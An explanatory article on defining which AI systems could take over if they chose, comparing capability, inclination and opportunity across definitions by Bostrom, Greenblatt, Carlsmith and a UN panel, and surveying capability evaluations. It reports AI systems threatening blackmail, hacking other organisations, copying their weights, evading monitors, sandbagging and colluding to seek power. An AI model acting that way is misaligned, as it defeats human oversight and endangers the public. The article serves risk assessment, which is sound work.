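# Identifying AI systems that could take over if they chose: capability, intent and opportunity

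## The three questions behind the phrase "could take over if it chose"

In a hypothetical AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain power over human institutions, such as governments, armies and banks, and humans cannot take it back. Researchers, AI companies and regulators want to identify the systems that could do this in advance, because proof from an actual takeover would come too late to be useful. These systems are often described as "systems that could take over if they chose", but people can agree on that phrase while disagreeing about which systems it covers.

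### Takeover and loss of control

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and takeover is its extreme form. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) copies itself onto rented servers in several countries, and the company that built it cannot find all the copies. The company has lost control of the agent, but this is not a takeover because the agent governs nobody. It would be a takeover if AI systems running a country's payments, power grid and military logistics stopped following the government's orders, and the government could neither switch them off nor do without them.

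The philosopher Adam Bales draws the boundary in a similar place. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. He excludes cases where a small group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or where AI makes the world too complex for anyone to steer. He treats power as roughly whatever helps with a wide range of aims, such as money. He names three ways humans could lose out: "domination" is illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" is the loss of people's ability to feed themselves, form ties and build decent lives, and "disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Most writing on takeover is about disenfranchisement.

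Loss of control has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares a range of definitions and finds that they disagree about how intelligent the system has to be and whether control can ever be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves room for recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The escaped agent above therefore meets the European definition, but it meets the stricter one only if tracking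 down its copies would be extremely costly or impossible.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has one of the looser definitions. Its list of alternatives includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which, read literally, covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction. Stix and colleagues divide the range of definitions into three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example.

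Definitions also differ on how humans lose control. The loss can be active, where an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, or passive, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps over years and without a single decisive event. Takeover in Bales's sense is active, as are the loss-of-control scenarios that Bengio and colleagues examine.

### Able, inclined, in a position to

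Suppose a bank wants to know whether an employee could empty its vault, which opens with a code and a key. The bank has to find out whether she knows the code, whether she is tempted to steal, and whether she has the key. It will learn more about temptation from an interview about her debts than from a test of her memory. Any combination of answers is possible, and each problem calls for a different response. The bank can change the code if she knows it, supervise her more closely if she is tempted, or lock the key away if she has it.

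The same questions apply to an AI system.

- Is it able to? This is its **capability**: what it would succeed in doing if it tried, given stated tools and resources.
- Would it? This is its **inclination**: how likely it is to attempt something it is able to do. Other writers say propensity, motive or intent.
- Is it in a position to? This is its **opportunity**: the access, permissions and setting that let it act on the world. Other writers say affordances or deployment environment.

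A system can fit the phrase "if it chose" without having a will of its own. Its inclination is what it tends to do, which one can estimate without settling whether the system has experiences. Bengio and colleagues similarly define the relevant capabilities purely by observable outputs and their effects. The inclination can also come from outside the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less control. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency of the system to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

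The three questions overlap somewhat, because a capability can create an opportunity. A persuasive employee, for example, may be able to get the branch manager to hand over his key. Stix and colleagues expect that future AI systems might similarly manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access or wider permissions. The question "what can it reach?" can therefore mean either what people have given the system or what it could go on to obtain by its own efforts.

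The words "if it chose" take intent as given for the sake of argument, which leaves the questions of capability and opportunity. "Could" is less clear. It might mean that the system could take over with the accounts and permissions it has now, or that it could do so if somebody gave it better ones. The bank employee without a key could empty the vault only in the second sense.

### Where the division comes from

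Detectives sort suspects by means, motive and opportunity. Motive matters less in court than in detective fiction. It is not in itself an element of a crime, so a court can convict without it, and prosecutors raise it mainly to make the accused's reasons plausible. Lawyers also distinguish motive, the reasons for an act, from intent, the guilty state of mind, but writers on AI often don't. More importantly, detectives investigate a crime that has already happened, whereas someone judging an AI system must estimate everything in advance.

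Criminologists turned the same idea into a theory of when harm happens. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on that theory, citing among others Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's "routine activity approach" of 1979. On this view, harmful conduct requires motivation, capability and weak control together. Huang and colleagues add that recent risk reports from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from the AI company Anthropic frame risk as a combination of means, motive and opportunity.

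For AI, Huang and colleagues score misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They multiply the scores because they consider all three factors necessary, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. Monitoring evasion is an odd fit for opportunity, though, because they assess it through the model's behaviours, such as deception, sabotage of controls and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability on a test). They therefore assess how well a model can evade a guard, whereas a criminologist would ask whether a guard was present. No separate factor covers the accounts and permissions that an operator gives the system.

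Military analysts arrived at a shorter formula. Helen Greenhough, a former defence analyst, traced the adage "threat equals capability times intent" to what appears to be its source, a paper of 1958 by the political scientist J. David Singer. As Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, reports, Singer's original wording was:

> Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

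This formula also multiplies its terms, so the perceived threat vanishes if either one is zero, however large the other is. Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough observes that the threat instead ended when the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent. As the formula came into common use in defence circles, it lost the words "perception" and "estimated". They were worth keeping because both terms are an observer's guesses, and the guesses rest on different kinds of evidence. Analysts can assess a state's forces and equipment, but to judge its intentions they rely on psychology, signals and how its leaders see their own situation.

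Singer's formula has no term for opportunity, perhaps because a state that owns an army can normally use it. An AI system, by contrast, acts through accounts, machines and permissions that somebody else controls. Singer's own proposal to put weapons in United Nations custody shows how capability and opportunity can be confused. The weapons would still exist, so someone using all three terms might say that the transfer removed the state's opportunity but not its capability.

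Bengio and colleagues use all three factors. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to or guided their report, so it is the closest the field has to a common text. They write that loss of control would require "sufficient capabilities" to undermine human control, a "harmful propensity" to use them that way, and an "enabling deployment environment" in which the systems "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". They state that capabilities alone are not enough. They also attribute much of the disagreement among experts about the risk to differing views on how capable future systems will be, how those systems will behave, or where people will deploy them.

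The vocabularies match only roughly.

| Source | Is it able to? | Would it? | Is it in a position to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | means | motive | opportunity |
| Singer's formula | estimated capability | estimated intent | no term |
| Bengio and colleagues | capabilities | propensity | deployment environment |
| Stix and colleagues | capabilities | propensities | deployment context, affordances, permissions |
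| Huang and colleagues | harm-enabling capability | misaligned motive | monitoring evasion (in part) |

Stix and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors, which belong to the AI system, and everything in the last column "extrinsic", which belongs to its surroundings. Some writers' summaries leave out the surroundings. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in advanced models, lists two requirements for loss of control: strong capabilities and propensities to use them to take control.

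### What exactly is under judgement

"It" in "if it chose" can stand for several things, and the answers change with the choice.

The smallest candidate is the model, a computer program that processes inputs to produce predictions, text or other outputs. Its behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set by training. Weights in a file do nothing on their own, so developers combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, content filters and tools, to form a usable system. They may also add scaffolding, extra software that helps the model with particular tasks. Stix and colleagues define a system broadly enough to include databases the model consults and particular kinds of prompts, so two systems with identical weights can still differ. Capability has a definite value only once the assessor has specified which tools the model gets, and opportunity is not a property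 of the model alone.

Companies also run many copies of one model at the same time. Bales notes that it is unclear whether a thousand conversations amount to a thousand AI systems or to a thousand threads of one. His argument does not depend on the answer, but the question matters for safety testing, because a test of one copy may miss what several could do together. Bales allows that a takeover might come from individual systems that outperform humans across many fields, or from cooperating systems that are each strong in a different field. He suggests that whether they would cooperate depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer such an alliance, and whether AI systems have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. Huang and colleagues tested for joint action directly. One of their four groups of simulated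 scenarios, "cooperative subversion", covers AI systems that coordinate to get around constraints that none of them could easily overcome alone.

The largest unit is a company's whole deployment, which includes all the running copies, the accounts they use, the software that monitors them and the staff who can shut them down. Barrett and colleagues draw on the engineering of safety-critical systems, where analysts treat control as a property of the whole system of people, machines and rules. They stress that such a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as designed. For example, a company might have one copy of a model write code, a second review it and a third install it. Together the copies can alter the company's servers, though none can do so alone, and an audit that checks each copy's permissions separately will miss this.

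### How one system gets two verdicts

Bengio and colleagues show how much the setting matters by comparing two customers who use the same model. One gives it access to cloud computing infrastructure, where it can create new computing resources and might copy its own weights to outside machines. The other uses it as a customer service chatbot with no such access. For this example, we assume that the model has the skills a takeover would need and that testers have found no sign that it would attempt one.

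Assessors may agree on every fact about the model and still classify the two systems differently, because they define the dangerous class differently. If they define it by capability, both systems belong to it. If they define it by opportunity, only the cloud system does, not the chatbot. If they define it by inclination, or require all three conditions at once, neither system does.

Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite case, an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Taken at face value, this is evidence of a bad inclination in a system with very little ability to act on it. A class defined by inclination might include that chatbot and exclude the far more capable model in the cloud.

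Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. On one view of domination, which Bales takes from Philip Pettit, a party that can illegitimately control others dominates them even if it never uses that power. Someone who accepts this view will consider a capable and well-placed AI system a problem as soon as it acquires that position, however well it behaves. Bales acknowledges that others deny that unused power disempowers anyone, and he focuses on power that AI systems actively exercise.

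A system's classification can also change while its weights stay the same. If an administrator gives the customer service chatbot a cloud credential, an assessor who judges by opportunity will now count it as a system that could take over, but one who judges by capability, and had already tested the model with such a credential, will classify it as before.

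## Deciding what "could take over" is to mean

The two assessors who disagreed about the chatbot with the cloud credential may both have reasoned correctly, because they meant different things by "could". Anyone who wants others to be able to check their verdict has to write down what they mean by "could", along with several other things that "could take over" leaves open.

### An old analysis of ability

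Since the early twentieth century, many philosophers have used a conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore. On this analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it were she to choose, or try, to. A swimmer sitting on the beach is able to swim because she would swim if she tried. She has this ability whether or not she feels like swimming, so the analysis separates ability from inclination, as "could take over if it chose" requires.

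The analysis has well-known problems. In 1956 J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it. His claim may be true even though he tried and failed, so a single failure doesn't prove inability. In 1968 Keith Lehrer gave the counterexample of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would take one if he chose to, but the aversion prevents him from choosing to, and it seems odd to call him able. A model whose training rules out any attempt at takeover would be a similar case. A capability assessor should still count that model as able and record the effect of the training under inclination, because someone who obtained the weights might reverse that effect with further training.

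Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the analysis to machine-learning models. Slightly simplified, their definition runs:

> A model can do X if and only if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

The background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the rest of the software around the model. "Aiming at X" replaces "trying". Evaluators find out what a model is aiming at by changing its input. Suppose a model answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". If the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question, its answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, and the correct answer would not be evidence that the model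 can add.

Harding and Sharadin then have evaluators discard every output that was not aimed at the task before counting successes. This matters for dangerous skills, because models often refuse to show them. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests to break into a test server and succeeds in four of the other five, its score is four out of five rather than four out of a hundred. But they caution that a result is weak evidence when the model tries so rarely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the same account and distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it).

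Any definition of capability built on repeated success is hard to apply to takeover, since nobody can run a hundred trial takeovers. Harding and Sharadin accept that no fixed test can measure some capabilities, including ones that most humans lack and ones that would be dangerous to create in a model. The ability to take over falls into both categories. An assessor can still use the definition to specify what she is estimating, even if she has to estimate it from lesser skills.

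### General and specific ability

Harding and Sharadin distinguish general ability, which is what someone could do in suitable conditions, from specific ability, which is what he could do here and now. In their example, "Jian can hit a home run" may be true while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false. If Jian has left his bat at home, he keeps the general ability but loses the specific one.

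Their main definition concerns general ability and is broad, because "some set of background conditions" can include tools and access that no operator plans to provide. The customer service chatbot may well have the general ability to copy its weights to outside machines, even though it has no account on any of them.

Harding and Sharadin advise evaluators to assess a model's specific ability with test cases like those it will encounter in deployment, varying only what can vary there. For example, users of a commercial chatbot on a website can typically change only the prompt. An assessor who follows this advice has to list the system's accounts, tools and permissions before saying what it is able to do, so "could" in this sense includes opportunity.

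A specific ability can also exist without the general one. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who cannot tell Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised the right answer for a certain set of vases. In a showroom that holds only those vases, he will identify every one correctly. Likewise, an AI system that has the administrator passwords for a payment network doesn't need skill at breaking in. An assessor who tests only general skills could clear that system by mistake.

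In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats a system's options as depending on its picture of the world as well as its capabilities and environment. A system might hold a valuable credential without recognising what the credential opens, in which case it would never take an option that it has on paper.

### Four quantities to fix

After the assessor has settled the setting, she can write the rest of the definition as a conditional probability. A system counts as able to take over if

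> P(takeover within time T, given that unit U tries and defenders respond with D) ≥ p

where U is the thing under judgement, p is the lowest chance of success that counts as "could", D is what defenders do in reply, and T is the time allowed.

Carlsmith tentatively counts each copy of a set of weights as a separate AI. He used to count a whole lineage as a single agent if its members worked towards the same outcomes. That unit could include updated versions of a model and successors it had trained to share its goals, but not copies that each cared about their own fate. He compares the copies to human clones, since a selfish person's clones would be rivals while an altruist's would in effect be more of the same agent. The simpler rule has odd results too. A single conversation with a chatbot may draw on several copies, though it feels like talking to one agent. And if one copy escapes, multiplies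 and takes over together with its offspring, he is inclined to call that the work of a single AI. In practice, he recommends tracking how easily the copies can coordinate, whether they have reason to, and how likely they are to be misaligned together.

The definition needs a minimum chance of success. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a flawless plan for taking over, but nobody would call it capable of producing such a plan. They add that the threshold should vary with the capability, since people may worry about some harmful outputs if a model produces them in any situation. For takeover the threshold should be low, because an AI system has to succeed only once. But Carlsmith points out that when the chance is fairly low, humans will probably survive a failed attempt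 and can learn from it.

A figure for p also means little unless the assessor says whether it is per attempt, per copy, or for all the copies over a year. If one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts would not be independent, because an early failure would alert the defenders and copies of one model would tend to repeat the same mistakes, but the assessor would still need to specify which figure she means.

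The assessor has to decide what defences the system would face. She could assume no safeguards, the safeguards now in place, or those plus whatever governments would add in an emergency. She also has to decide what the world is like when the system arrives. Carlsmith argues that by the time the first superintelligent agent (one vastly better than humans across the board) arrives, somewhat weaker AI systems would already have spent time improving cybersecurity and testing the monitoring. These systems would strengthen the defence only if they stayed on the human side, so an assumption about defenders can include a hidden assumption about what other AI systems are inclined to do.

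Whether a system could take over depends partly on how much time it has. A system that would be harmless with ten minutes might be dangerous with two years, because it could earn money, gather computing power and improve itself. Carlsmith therefore asks whether a minimal superintelligence, one that barely qualifies as superintelligent, could take over "as is", meaning without upgrading itself first, under a time limit and against competent containment. He thinks the question is open enough to be worth asking, but his best guess is that such a system would easily escape present-day containment and that several paths to takeover would then be plausible. An assessor who allows enough time for the system to train successors also has to decide whether a takeover by a successor counts as the system's own.

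### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition normally applies to a single system, which would have to overcome whatever defence the rest of civilisation could muster. It includes no time limit or probability of success, though "sufficient" suggests that success is close to certain. It is also stricter than the usual sense of takeover, because AI systems could gain irreversible power over human institutions without dominating the whole world.

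Whether an AI system could take over depends on its competition as well as on the system itself. The same system might confer world domination if every rival were five years behind, but very little advantage if three other companies had systems almost as good. In one simple model of AI progress, each project's growth keeps accelerating, so even a small lead eventually becomes arbitrarily large. Carlsmith doubts that this model would hold given real-world complications. He considers it "disturbingly plausible", but far from obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast.

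Almost everyone would agree that a system with a decisive strategic advantage belongs in the dangerous class, but systems without one can be dangerous too. A system with a 20 per cent chance of permanently seizing control lacks this advantage, so an assessor who relied on Bostrom's term alone would have to classify it as not dangerous.

### Takeover-capable AI and the problem of delay

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls an AI takeover-capable once plausible interventions on the institutions that humans are known to control, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. He chose this threshold because, once AI has passed it, warning the world is much less useful and human institutions can no longer so easily claim a say in what happens.

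A system can meet the test in two ways. First, it may be able to take over by itself, in a way that intervention could not stop. A group of copies running out of control inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat them by forcing the company to greatly improve its security. Second, a group of humans may be able to use the AI to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention. Bales would not call that an AI takeover, since the humans end up in charge. An assessor who wants to identify systems that could take over if *they* chose should record this second case separately.

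Another participant in the same online discussion objected by asking what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of takeover below 25 per cent if it were the only country able to build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground, so stopping it for good would be extremely difficult and costly. The participant concluded that Greenblatt had to either count delay as prevention or set a low bar for which interventions are "plausible".

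The objection is a good one. If prevention had to be permanent, an AI of quite modest ability could meet the test simply because its owner was on course to build a much stronger one. Greenblatt replied that delay should count, because he wanted to mark the point at which aggressive intervention by many parties might still come too late. Counting delay keeps the definition from covering almost everything, but he gives no minimum length for it. Few people would say that governments had prevented a takeover if they held a system back for only two weeks, though a delay of ten years could reasonably count. A sensible minimum would be the time defenders need to change the outcome, for example by replacing the system or hardening the networks it would attack. The assessor has to give a figure for that time.

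The objector had earlier suggested a different fix, which was to count a system only if the AI itself had more than a 25 per cent chance of taking over. Humans could help it, knowingly or because it had manipulated them, but the AI would have to hold the power at the end. This version excludes human-led takeovers and sets p at 25 per cent, but it lacks the explicit assumption about how institutions respond that distinguishes Greenblatt's test.

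That assumption also has a drawback, because which interventions are plausible depends on politics. If a government dissolved the agency that would have ordered a shutdown, a system might become takeover-capable without any change to its weights or permissions. Someone who uses Greenblatt's test to classify models therefore needs to repeat it when the institutions change.

### Global vulnerability conditions

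Carlsmith requires a much lower chance of success. He calls an option a "dangerous rogue option" if it has a non-trivial probability of giving an AI power that nobody intended it to have. Humanity is in a "global vulnerability condition" when AI systems would have such options for a full-scale, possibly irrecoverable seizure of control unless people actively worked to restrict them. Safety then depends on those efforts, on the AI systems not choosing to seek power, or on both. Stix and colleagues call a related idea a state of vulnerability.

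Vulnerability can be local instead of global, meaning that a model is a serious problem for the company training it but not yet for humanity. For example, without monitoring, a model might be able to manipulate its own training to preserve its values but have no way to escape the company's servers.

In a "vulnerability to motivations" condition, the restrictions no longer block all the dangerous options. A company might know, for instance, that its model could hack through the security measures and copy itself elsewhere, and rely on the model not wanting to. The broader condition concerns what AI systems could do without active restrictions, while vulnerability to motivations concerns what they could do with the actual restrictions in place. This resembles the difference between general and specific ability. Imagining an AI without restrictions is harder than it sounds, however. Carlsmith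 pictures a developer who isn't worried about rogue behaviour at all, then concedes that even this developer would restrict the AI somewhat to make a product that customers can use and the law permits.

He also separates "easy" power-seeking, which is highly likely to succeed, from power-seeking that only has a real chance of success. Describing what an AI "can do" hides this difference. A person "could" rob the local drug store and might get away with it, but how hard it would be affects whether she tries. How much the difficulty affects an AI's choice depends on how the AI weighs success against failure.

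Unlike Bostrom's term, the definition also explicitly covers groups. Carlsmith distinguishes three cases:

- In unilateral power-seeking, one AI is enough.
- In coordinated power-seeking, several AI systems work together. A model whose job is to monitor another might approve behaviour that it recognises as a bid for power.
- In uncoordinated power-seeking, they act independently. One company's model goes rogue, people turn to a rival company's model for help, and that model then goes rogue on its own account.

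More has to go wrong in the group cases. All the AI systems involved must be misaligned, and they must either be able and willing to cooperate or all rebel so close together that humans cannot correct one failure before the next. Carlsmith still expects group vulnerability to be harder to avoid than a single dominant system. Restricting a superintelligent agent would probably take work nearly as good as the agent's own, and if other powerful AI agents do that work, humans depend on those agents too. He thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

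A vulnerability condition is hard to apply to a particular system mainly because it describes a whole situation. Two models may together create a vulnerability condition that neither would create alone, and the definition does not specify whether both belong in the dangerous class. It is safer to classify the pair as a unit and to say so.

### The UN panel's wording

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* calls this a "practical threshold", and it is much easier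 to check than world domination.

This defines loss of control, not takeover, and it doesn't require the loss to be permanent. On that point it is looser than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although Yoshua Bengio led that report and co-chairs the panel. The definition refers to a single system, but the brief deals with a group. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel writes that agents "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned". An assessor who applies the definition to one agent at a time might therefore miss the kind of event that prompted it.

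The word "cannot" is also a claim about ability, here the ability of humans, and it has the same ambiguity. Operators may be able to stop a system in principle, with the right tools and enough warning, but be unable to stop it tonight with the staff on duty. Since the panel's purpose is practical, the specific reading makes more sense. "Reliably" then takes the place of p, but it works in the opposite direction, because the threshold is met if humans fail too often, even if they sometimes succeed.

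A threshold this low can be crossed without any prospect of takeover. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times, holds that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. An assessor who wanted to use the panel's wording as a test for takeover would have to add that the system could bring about the situation it describes by trying, and that humans could not reverse it.

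### One system under all four

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model. If all the copies tried to take over without any restrictions, they would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within a year. The company's monitoring cuts this to 1 per cent. If governments ordered the data centres to shut down within a few weeks, the chance would fall to almost nothing for the next ten years.

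The copies lack a decisive strategic advantage, and they fail Greenblatt's test because intervention would still work. But they create a global vulnerability condition of the coordinated kind, since 10 per cent is surely not trivial. Whether humanity is also vulnerable to their motivations depends on whether 1 per cent is trivial, which Carlsmith leaves open. The panel's wording applies only if the company's staff cannot reliably stop the copies. If the staff lost track of where half the copies were running, the wording might apply at once, even if the chance of takeover had barely changed.

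| Definition | Unit judged | Chance that counts as "could" | Defenders' assumed reply | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | normally one system | close to certain; no figure | resistance by the rest of civilisation | not stated |
| Takeover-capable AI (Greenblatt) | an AI, acting alone or in the hands of a human group | "plausible"; no figure | all plausible interventions on human institutions | a few months for the interventions; minimum delay not stated |
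| Global vulnerability condition (Carlsmith) | one AI or several, coordinated or not | non-trivial; highly likely in the "easy" variant | no active restrictions; existing restrictions in the "motivations" variant | not stated |
| Loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | an autonomous AI system | human control is no longer reliable | whatever humans can actually do | the present; need not be permanent |

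## Measuring the capability to seize control

Nobody can run a trial takeover, so evaluators test the skills a takeover would need, usually one at a time. Someone then has to judge from the scores whether the system could seize control, and that judgement still rests mostly on argument.

### The skills a takeover would need

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and describe the list as non-exhaustive. If one merges the overlapping entries and adds the cyber and research skills that they discuss alongside it, six components remain:

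- Long autonomous work means planning and carrying out a project over days or weeks, despite setbacks, with nobody steering.
- Cyber offence means breaking into computer systems. It could give an AI system access that nobody granted, and it could hamper people who were trying to regain control.
- Persuasion means getting people to believe or do things, such as widening the system's permissions or putting off a shutdown.
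- Self-replication means copying the model's weights and code to new machines and keeping the copies running.
- AI research means improving AI models, including the system's own successors, so progress here could raise all the other skills.
- Strategic deception means systematically giving others false beliefs, especially about the system's own aims and actions. It helps to be able to predict what people believe, and to know whether the current task is a test.

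In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described how AI systems might use such skills. In the transcript that podcast host Rob Wiblin published, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

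In the second lecture, Christiano said he expects AI systems to have advantages over humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks current systems are already adept at complex cyber attacks, and that more powerful ones could also run manipulation campaigns, create novel weapons and commandeer robots and other infrastructure. If progress since 2018 is any guide, he said, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

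He also explained why people might not simply switch such systems off. A shutdown needs many people to agree, and the AI systems could disrupt that agreement. Giving them up would also be risky while other companies and countries kept using them.

Christiano's account and the six components both cover hacking and persuasion, but the six components leave out drones, robots and weapons. A system could therefore score highly on all six even if nobody had checked whether it could win or hold anything by force.

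### How long a model can work alone

METR measures a model's ability to do long autonomous work by the length of the tasks it can finish. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

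In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

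To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate the curve of success rate against task length to find where it crosses 50 per cent, and small changes in the curve's assumed shape change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make, because METR has to know how long each one takes a skilled person.

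"At least 16 hours" could therefore mean 20 hours or 200, and the difference matters when judging whether a system could run a campaign lasting weeks. The trend gives only a rough guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every four months. If a 16-hour horizon doubled at that rate, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in just over 13 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take almost two years.

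A 50 per cent success rate is also far from reliable. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, when METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50 per cent success rate was over five hours. A takeover attempt would require many tasks to succeed, although a system that can check its work and try again needs less reliability on each.

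Christiano cited another test, in which the non-profit Center for AI Safety gives AI systems jobs of about ten hours, of the kind clients hire freelancers to do. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him saying that AI systems completed about 40 per cent of these jobs acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. Scores on this test can still rise, and its jobs look more like ordinary paid work than benchmark tasks usually do.

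Some of the best evidence is private. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data on the pace of progress but could not publish the results, so outsiders have to take them on trust. Paul Christiano said on a podcast that the data he had seen were consistent with the pace having roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months. The blogger Zvi (2026), reviewing the podcast in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, considered that about what one would have expected from the public trends.

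### Breaking into a network

Attacking an organisation's network takes a chain of actions, most of which depend on earlier ones. AISI tests this with a 32-step scenario on a range, which is a simulated network for practice attacks. This is harder than 32 separate puzzles because one failure can end the run.

A model with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no second tries, will complete about 15 steps on average and all 32 in 19 per cent of runs (0.95³²). If its chance per step rises to 99 per cent, the average rises to about 27 steps and the share of complete runs to 72 per cent. A small improvement in each skill can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Assessors who look only at complete runs may get little warning of this, so they should also track the average number of steps completed.

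The result also depends on whether anyone is defending the range. If nobody responds to alarms, a clumsy attack scores as well as a quiet one, and a high score shows only that the model could get through an undefended network.

Since July 2026, evidence has also come from real networks. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI revealed that its system had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* mentions that, according to some observers, people had disabled some guardrails in these cases. That matters for judging how the models would behave in ordinary use, but much less for judging capability, because guardrails that make a model refuse do not reduce what it could achieve if it tried.

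### Copying itself

AISI also tests models separately on tasks that self-replication would require. In its 2025 results, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and less consistently on the others. Bengio and colleagues add that, as of February 2026, models could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks.

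At least one laboratory study went further and found that a model copied code and weights to new servers when given the opportunity. The researchers had told the model that the weights were its own. This shows that a model may be able to do the copying itself, but the study left out much of what makes replication hard in practice, such as paying for machines and keeping them running while people try to shut them down.

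Both models in the AISI results are now old. METR's time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one hour, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. An assessor can treat the two older models' successes as a minimum for later models, but should not assume that later models will fail where those two did. The identity check also does not stop a system whose operator has given it a verified cloud account.

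### Whether the model was trying

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model's failure at a task is evidence against its capability only if the model was trying to do the task. A capability score therefore assumes that the model tried, and evaluators have to make sure it did.

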